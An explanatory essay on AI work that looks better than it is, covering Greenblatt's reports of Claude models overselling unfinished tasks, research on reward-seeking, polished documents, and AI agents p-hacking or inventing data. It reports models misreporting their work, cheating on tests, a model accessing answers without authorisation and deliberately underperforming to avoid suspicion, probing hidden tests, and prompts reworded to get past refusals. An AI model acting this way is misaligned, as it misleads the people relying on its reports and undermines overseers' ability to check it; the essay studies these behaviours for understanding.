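In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes this problem in two large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt gave them long, difficult projects, often unsupervised, and found that they regularly oversold the results.

In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on other things while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. The write-up called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

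The model tended to leave out difficult parts whose absence wasn't obvious. Its reports on unfinished work often listed many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the gaps in passing or not at all. When a reviewer pointed out a gap, the model might cite time constraints that didn't exist. Greenblatt eventually required that, before stopping, it work through a checklist and output a sentence stating that it had done so, but it sometimes output the sentence without having done the work.

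Having a second AI review the work helped only partly. When the working model launched the reviewer itself, the instructions it gave sometimes led to a softer review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the work had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He also found that reviewers' ratings could track real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better. His tailored prompts and reviews fixed about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another.

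Greenblatt once had several AI runs try to raise a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches. One approach scored so well because it was blatantly cheating. The merging model didn't clearly flag this, and Greenblatt wasted time having it refine the combination. When he asked, it immediately confirmed the cheating.

He suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. Penalties for length or for running out of room may also have rewarded stopping early. He thinks the result is a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than one coherent aim.

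His forecasts, made in April 2026, depend on how hard the work is to check. Besides the 70% chance of a large reduction within a year, he gave a 45% chance that the problems would virtually disappear on tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can settle the question.

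This is one user's experience, without a systematic count of failures, and Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary software tasks to see much less of it. Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also describes current models as routinely downplaying problems and writing code to fit particular tests, though still somewhat incoherently. It comes from the same organisation, so it adds only modest support.

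### Newer models and how they differ

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, but he saw much more blatant cheating from it. The increase may partly reflect a change in his tasks, because around the time Opus 4.6 came out, he began giving models more tasks on which they were more likely to cheat. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

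Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned release so far on nearly every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt, going only by published documents, guessed that the model was somewhat better aligned, but not hugely. It still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, much as earlier models had. He also noted that companies work to improve the alignment measures they have. Those measures are proxies too, and a model's scores on them can improve more than its behavior in actual use.

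*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two further cases. In the first, from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the second, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests during a pre-release evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

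These cases are a reason to doubt that greater ability alone will solve the problem, though they concern cheating more than overselling and don't settle Greenblatt's forecast, which runs until April 2027.

### Siding with the grader

A model that never cheats may still behave well for the wrong reason. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. For example, a model could notice a way to cheat on a coding test, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the task properly. It would be seeking reward without hacking, and might cheat if the grader were weaker.

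A model that follows the automatic grader can look just like one that does what its developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. The first copy should therefore be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it follows the grader.

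They could have put these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a simple coding test, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

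The late version had also broken the promise at roughly the higher rate before it was trained on any documents. It became honest because it learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also described leaders who preferred a finished task.

The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often favoured the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, although the strength of the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, training made comparatively little difference. Højmark and colleagues separately applied the method to versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions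 shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This result matters for overselling when the grader is easily impressed, because a model that pursues the grader's approval will then pursue whatever looks correct, but it doesn't measure overselling itself. OpenAI also did not release these versions of o3, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find it. That was one person's course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training has this effect.

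### Why varied training might make it worse

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, so it could become more common if developers train on a wider range of tasks, as they might in the hope of keeping any single trick from working for long.

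Training on more kinds of task can favor habits that help on all of them over tricks that work on only one. Suppose 10,000 training updates are spread evenly across ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 updates to develop. With a thousand kinds, it gets about ten. A habit that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward, can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical toy model, reward-seeking can likewise start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the tasks are varied enough.

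Doing the job properly and seeking reward both work across many environments, so variety in training favors both over narrow tricks but doesn't by itself decide between them. They earn the same reward if the graders are accurate, but seeking reward earns more if enough graders reward work for looking good. On this reasoning, a developer who adds a hundred new tasks with careless graders may end up with a model that is better at working out what graders reward.

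### Could it be a lack of ability?

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the models aren't yet good enough. GPT-4 may have missed the clue in the consultants' interview notes because it couldn't make the connection. The legal model may have run out of space. Greenblatt often can't tell whether a failure comes from a lack of ability or a tendency to make things look good. When a model relaxes the constraints of a hard task without saying so, he suspects both. He attributes most of the drop in unfinished work between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to a larger context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once.

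Users may also overestimate how one-sided the errors are. They throw away work that visibly fails, so the bad work they discover later is mostly work that looked good. They would get a similar impression from a model whose errors were random.

The best evidence that ability is only part of the explanation comes from experiments that change something else. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model closely matched training. Both copies were able to keep their promise, but one broke it almost ten times as often as the other. Wen and colleagues trained the same kind of model with a different reward, and its wrong answers became much less misleading.

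Greenblatt's evidence is more ambiguous. Models that admit to unfinished work as soon as someone asks apparently had the information all along. In another case, a model set up some new computers with a script that reported errors, told him the job was done, and acknowledged the errors when he asked, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a question like "did you complete the full instructions?" also hints that the answer is no, and Greenblatt mentions that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume an issue existed. To find out how reliable the admissions are, someone would have to ask the same question about finished work and count how often models wrongly say it is unfinished.

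In practice the two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that can't score well by doing the task can raise its score only by making the attempt look better. Training will reinforce that if the grader doesn't notice. More capable models should therefore do this less on any given task, but people also give them harder work, which is harder to grade.

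## Polished documents

Like a hurried grader during AI training, a manager judges a colleague's report partly by its clear prose and tidy slides. This shortcut used to work fairly well. Writing clearly about a subject takes time and some understanding of it, so people who hadn't done the work rarely produced a polished document.

### Why polish used to indicate substance

Economists call a feature like this a signal. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how employers can learn something from a degree even if studying teaches nothing useful for the job. The degree only has to take less effort for able people than for others, so that the others don't find it worthwhile.

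Polish can likewise signal that a report is sound. Suppose a firm's careful authors write 50 sound reports and its careless authors write 50 weak ones. A careful author already knows what the report needs to say and can polish it in two hours. A careless author needs ten, because much of that time goes into working out what the report means. Each would spend up to five hours to get the credit for a polished report, so only the careful authors polish theirs, and a reader can trust every polished report.

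Real offices are messier, since some careful people write badly and some careless people write well. Suppose that 40 of the sound reports and 10 of the weak ones end up polished. A polished report is then sound 80% of the time, and a plain one 20% of the time. The general rule is:

odds that a polished report is sound = odds that any report is sound × (share of sound reports with polish ÷ share of weak reports with polish)

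Here that is 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 4 to 1.

If an AI assistant cuts the time for polishing to five minutes for everyone, both kinds of author polish everything, the fraction in brackets becomes 1, and polish no longer helps the reader tell sound reports from weak ones. This happens because polishing now takes less time than careless authors are willing to spend for the credit. If AI had only cut their polishing time from ten hours to six, they still wouldn't have bothered.

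| Situation | Sound reports with polish | Weak reports with polish | Chance that a polished report is sound | Chance that a plain report is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone polishes with AI | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | no plain reports |
| Careless authors use AI more | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 45% | 83% |
| Everyone uses AI, and careless authors write twice as much | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 | 33% | no plain reports |

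Polish can even become a sign of weak work if careless authors adopt AI more readily than careful ones. A polished report is then slightly more likely to be weak than sound, and plain reports are more reliable.

When everyone uses AI only to polish, the result is only a shortfall, because no report gets worse. But the reader's decisions may well get worse. Suppose the firm gains one unit when the reader acts on a sound report and loses one when the reader acts on a weak one. If the reader acted on every polished report, the firm used to gain 40 and lose 10, for a net gain of 30. Once every report is polished, it gains 50 and loses 50, for a net gain of zero. Realising that polish no longer indicates quality doesn't restore the 30. To do that, the reader has to check the reports or find something that careless authors still struggle to produce, such as a good answer to an unexpected question.

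Judging reports by their polish was also unfair to some authors before AI. A careful analyst writing in a second language might also have needed ten hours to polish a report, and the reader in the example ignored ten sound reports because they were plain. Reports like these get read when AI makes polishing easier.

### Job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of breakdown on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one engaged with the particular job. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. They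 also used the site's click data to measure how long most applicants had spent between opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half on each proposal. The same freelancer wrote better-tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. So it made sense for employers to prefer tailored proposals, even though the proposals themselves were worth nothing to them.

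| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
| Higher chance of a five-star job, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none detected |

Proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, averaged 11.9. Among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted a five-star job, but employers can't see how long a proposal took and could no longer reliably infer it from the text.

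Galdin and Silbert used a simulation, rather than observed hiring, to produce their often-cited estimate that employers hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed all the information employers got from written proposals. In the simulated market, freelancers compete more on price, which hurts able ones because they tend to charge more. Wages fall by 5% and freelancers are 4% worse off overall. Employers are very slightly better off because lower wages more than make up for the weaker workers.

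Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs on the same site in the months around the tool's launch. Only freelancers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with the rest. Using it raised the tailoring of a cover letter by about 1.3 standard deviations. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks, where an employer contacts an applicant, fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still tailored their letters by hand got less credit for it. Employers relied more on work history, and the correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score rose by 22%, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

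Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. They call this result preliminary, and their data end five months after the tool's launch. On this evidence, the tool made cover letters much better tailored without improving how well the market filled and completed jobs.

Most freelancers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. The same freelancer was more likely to get an offer when they edited for longer. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the offer rate, which is about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. Galdin and Silbert found that AI-assisted proposals that took longer scored lower on tailoring, so employers may have been responding to something that tailoring scores miss. Another possible explanation is that freelancers edited more when the job suited them.

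### Scientific papers

Polish can become a bad sign in research papers too. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. To detect AI use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those older abstracts. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

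AI-assisted papers had more complex writing in all three archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared for promotional language. It also appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, where Kusumegi and colleagues used the referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions as the outcome instead of publication.

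This doesn't show that AI made anyone's paper worse. Complexity may partly reflect how much of the text the AI wrote, and authors with less to say may have left more of the writing to it. Referees may also have recognised the style and marked it down. The detection method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what the AI gives them, so careless authors are overrepresented among the papers it labels "AI-assisted". The researchers say they can't establish cause and effect. Publication within at most 18 months is also a rough proxy for research quality.

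After their first AI-assisted paper, authors also posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. Editors therefore have more to read just as one of their shortcuts fails. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the fame of an author or university instead, much as employers on Freelancer.com fell back on reputation. They also suggest using AI reviewers, though a convincing write-up can sway AI reviewers too.

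Some of the additional papers probably come from good researchers whose main obstacle was writing in English. The increase ranged from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

### The workslop survey

Inside a company, an empty but polished document makes extra work for whoever has to use it. The word "workslop" comes from Harvard Business Review's *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), an article by researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. These recipients estimated that, on average, it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work and that they spent 1 hour 56 minutes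 dealing with each instance.

The researchers combined the time estimates with the respondents' own reports of their salaries and arrived at a cost of $186 a month. They then scaled this up to a company with 10,000 employees, 41% of them affected:

10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.2 million a year

The $186 must therefore be the monthly cost per affected worker, although BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* labels it a monthly cost per employee. Averaged over the whole staff, the cost is about $76 per employee a month.

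All these figures are recipients' own estimates, and nobody examined the documents. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the subject. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes the company as a leadership coaching platform, and a BetterUp infographic on the subject ends by pitching a product that "turns AI investments into real performance gains".

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, raises more serious objections. The survey asked about work that recipients *believed* was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, poor or apparently low-effort, so someone who dislikes AI prose could count a usable memo. It also had no baseline, and colleagues spent hours fixing bad reports before AI too. If a worker used to lose three hours a month to such reports and now loses four, AI has added one hour, not four. The cost estimate also didn't subtract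 the time that good AI-assisted work saved. The survey is decent evidence that many employees think they receive workslop, but it can't establish that their companies get less done.

A follow-up, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reported that 53% of respondents admitted to sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality at least some of the time. One in ten said this was true of half or more of the AI-generated work they sent. These admissions are more convincing than recipients' suspicions, because senders know whether they used AI. The article attributes the problem to overwork and vague orders to use AI. One executive complained that in their organisation, "Quantity and 'use of AI' is prized more than quality and effectiveness." Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive.

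The preprint *Workslop* reports that, of 962 American desk workers, 38% had received workslop, which took up about 3.4 hours of their time a month, and 52.7% had sent some. Its definition and results are so close to BetterUp's that it is probably not independent evidence.

Other companies' surveys also find a lot of rework, but some suggest that AI still helps on balance. Business users of AI surveyed by the software company Zapier spent about 4.5 hours a week cleaning up AI output, but only 1% said that AI made them less productive, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. HR Dive cites a report by Workday, another software company, which found that rework and poor output cancelled nearly 40% of the productivity gains from AI. If that is right, about 60% of the gains remained. Both companies sell AI products, so they have an interest in AI looking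 useful, the opposite of BetterUp's interest.

### Deloitte's invented references

Footnotes are a form of polish too. To cite pages 47 to 49 of a book, an author once had to find the book, or at least someone else who had cited it. Detailed references were therefore some evidence that the author had done some reading.

On 23 December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to independently review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare, was working as intended. The review cost A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025). The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code.

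In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had also used AI tools just before delivering the report, to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors.

The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It cited an apparently nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for a real one by Terry Carney. It also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

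Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. Someone outside the field would have seen only neatly formatted footnotes. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist presented examples to the department, which demanded an explanation from Deloitte the same day.

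Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 8 September a deputy secretary asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the reported price. She also objected that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused the errors, although it had told the Department of Finance. On 26 September Deloitte sent corrected versions, which disclosed for the first time that it had used AI to analyse the code. By the time the department published the new report in early October, Deloitte had agreed to a partial refund (Fortune, 2025). In an apology dated 14 October, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025).

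The false references don't prove that the advice was wrong, and Deloitte maintained that the corrections left every finding and recommendation unchanged. But in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, Rudge points out that the new version sometimes replaced a single invented reference with five or more new ones. If AI had garbled the citation of a real source, one correction should have been enough. The replacements suggest that Deloitte may have made some of its claims first and looked for sources later.

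### When AI help improves the work

For some documents, clear writing is a large part of the objective. A clearer email is better for the customer, regardless of how much effort it took to write. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton on a similar job site, in which an older kind of writing assistance, without generative AI, helped applicants get work. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. The better writing probably helped employers understand what each applicant could do, because if it had only misled them about applicants' ability, they should have been disappointed once the work began.

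This is stronger evidence than a high mark for the text itself, because employers judged the workers after seeing their work. Many studies of AI-assisted writing rely on graders, who may reward polish even when they don't know which texts had AI help, as they did with the consultants' recommendations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that generative AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing but has mixed effects on quality. In an experiment with law students, GPT-4 modestly improved the quality of their work overall, and weaker students benefited most. In a different experiment, skilled creative workers produced worse results when AI did most of the writing, because they stuck too closely to its draft.

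Research abstracts are a favourable case for AI, since the research already exists and the AI only has to describe it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts for an imaginary conference and others reviewed them. The researchers concluded that AI-generated abstracts could become about as acceptable as human-written ones with minimal revision. This saves authors work, but an acceptable abstract can still describe a weak study.

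Results also vary between tasks within one office. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, covers a six-month trial of Microsoft's AI assistant. According to Fudzilla, staff using it wrote emails and report summaries slightly faster and slightly better than colleagues without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were noticeably worse and needed correcting.

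Drug companies have tried AI on much longer documents. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes using it to draft the written summaries in an application to begin testing a new drug in people. AI cut the time for a first draft by 97%, with acceptable quality, but the drafts were repetitive and three to five times as long as human-written ones. At that rate, a 20-page summary becomes 60 to 100 pages, and the regulator has to read them all unless someone cuts the draft.

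## Data analysis that finds the wanted result

An analyst who tries enough versions of an analysis will usually find one that gives a statistically significant result, a model that fits well or a chart with a clear trend, even if the conclusion it supports is false. An AI assistant can try hundreds of versions in a single session. The resulting report can mislead readers, because they take such results as a sign that the conclusion is true.

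Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run programs, a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. A few minutes later the agent reported that better-educated people did fewer leisure activities a month, with a p-value of 0.019. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the variables are unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is 0.05 or lower. That interpretation only works for a comparison chosen in advance, and the agent had compared every pair of variables, as it disclosed. Ten unrelated variables make 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has a p-value of 0.019 or lower is about 58%.

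### Why more attempts produce more findings

Suppose an analyst tests 20 false claims at the 5% level, and the tests are independent. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Picking the best score has a similar effect. Suppose someone tests 100 equally accurate forecasting models, and each accuracy score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of one percentage point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest will average about 2.5 points, so the winning model will look about 2.5 points more accurate than it is. This is a pure case of regressional Goodhart, because the winner's lead is entirely due to chance.

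| Attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 standard errors |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |

In practice, variants of an analysis usually share data, so their errors are correlated, and picking the best one inflates the result less than it would if the errors were independent. If the errors of every pair of the 100 models had a correlation of 0.75, the best-scoring model would look about 1.25 points better than it is.

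Choosing the luckiest of 100 equally good models causes only a shortfall, because the chosen model is no worse than the others. But searching can cause a reversal when the question is whether something works at all. A single planned test of a useless programme gives a false positive 5% of the time, and an analyst who keeps looking may get one most of the time.

AI agents also pick out favorable results when they build models. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test by Owen in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

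P-hacking, or searching data for significant results, is much older than AI. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and later had 18 papers retracted. Researchers have good reason to want significant results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

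Searching for an analysis that gives the wanted result now takes less work. In experiments from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. Each such analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to it. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers told an AI agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and invited it to explore the data freely. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

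GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on new data with no effect, the programs found one only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test should. The analyses themselves were fine, and the false findings came from choosing among them after seeing the results. The researchers also tested Luna on 102 datasets drawn from three published studies, after making sure that the "treatment" had no effect, and Luna reported significant results in 97% of them.

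The agents often disclosed that they had searched through many tests. Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300, while Luna adjusted 58%. But the p-value they submitted with a finding was never the adjusted one, and only 7% to 25% of reports on significant findings, depending on the agent, gave the adjusted value in their opening. As with the oversold research tasks, someone who reads only the summary will be misled.

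The same model can behave very differently on another task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a famous 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose on that basis because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". In reruns on random parts of the data, it was no more likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked good. Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of reruns where the result was at least as significant as before, and in 7.2% of the others.

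### Hints and instructions

A request can also favour a particular answer. Miao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told each agent in a short paragraph that it held pro- or anti-immigration views, but asked all of them to be rigorous. In the first of ten rounds of modelling, the two groups got nearly the same results. The gap between them widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. A gap appeared even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

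Newer models seem less susceptible to an assigned belief. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment, 22 of 37 Sonnet 4.6 analyses that passed a quality check gave a significant result in the direction of the belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. But Luna, which wasn't swayed by the political hint, still found an effect in 98% of the useless programmes when asked for something compelling.

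In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same immigration question and told them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with this instruction, up from 2 of 20 ordinary runs. Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 3 to 5. Merely telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis made little difference.

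Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the way it drew a conclusion from them did. In half of the ordinary runs, it cited a rule from its plan in its conclusion, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the instruction, it did so in only 2 of 20 runs. In most of the runs that supported the hypothesis, it had never said what would count as support.

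Similar requests come up at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests. These tests show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another wanted a valid reason to remove a date whose removal would make the result significant. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings. Daley and colleagues don't say how common this was. They also cite Asher and colleagues, who found that rewording such a request can get past coding agents' refusals.

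### Invented and placeholder data

An agent that can't get the data it needs may make some up. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the Earth sciences, reports that after a failed download, agents put random numbers in variables named like climate-model output. Early in development, agents also published synthetic climate records with high confidence and cited real datasets as their source. The developers have since banned synthetic substitutes. A tool that can't reach its source must now report a failure and name what is missing, so users sometimes get no answer.

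*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which an agent only partly disclosed that it had invented data. The model minimax-m3 was combining results from several studies, and the tool it used to read one of them replied that the figures were in unreadable images and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then assumed a baseline weight gain of about 2,800 grams for that study, worked out the group averages from the study's verbal descriptions, and reported pooled effects with p-values as low as 0.047. It called this step a "reconstruction". Some of its other inputs were real, and the paper describes such inventions as rare. But readers can't tell from the word "reconstruction" that the main conclusion depends on numbers nobody measured, and an exact p-value suggests that the numbers were measured.

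### Fixed plans, logs and held-back data

Reviewing the finished analysis does little to reveal a search for the wanted result. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the opposing analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample. Reviewers need to know what else the agent tried, or the analyst has to restrict the search beforehand.

**A plan fixed in advance** specifies the outcome, the people to include, the statistical model and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Someone has to write it before the agent opens the data, because agents start analyzing early. In the minimum-wage task, Luna ran an analysis before saving any script in 98% of its reruns. The drawback is less flexibility, since a plan can't cover a pattern nobody expected. Daley and colleagues therefore let staff look anywhere while debugging, but say that decisions to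 launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

If a language model also produces the data, for instance by labelling documents, researchers can try different models and prompts as well until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests preregistering the analysis plan and then running the final test on a model released later, though researchers then have to wait for that release.

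**A log of every specification** lets readers adjust for the number of analyses tried. The simplest adjustment multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so 0.01 becomes 0.2 after 20 tests. This can make real effects statistically insignificant. In the minimum-wage task, Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. A log also leaves out the analyses an agent would have tried if the data had looked different. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran Sol on different parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194 tests.

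They propose rerunning the agent on many random parts of the data instead, and multiplying the reported p-value by

λ = P(agent picks this analysis, given a p-value at least as low as reported) / P(agent picks this analysis)

If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the correction has no effect. For Luna's findings in the simulated trials, the median λ was about 19, and the correction cut false positives from 98% to 5%. For Sol's minimum-wage result, the correction gave 0.053 rather than 0.70. But it took 640 reruns per finding in the simulated trials, which would cost about $1,100 at the price Miao and colleagues paid per analysis. The correction also misses real effects. With 240 reruns, it detected a moderate effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance.

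Logs of AI-run analyses are easy to misread. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica (2026) had Claude Code reanalyse one of her studies in many ways. It worked quickly, but summarised the results as the share of analyses that were statistically significant. That share means little because it depends on which analyses the agent happened to include.

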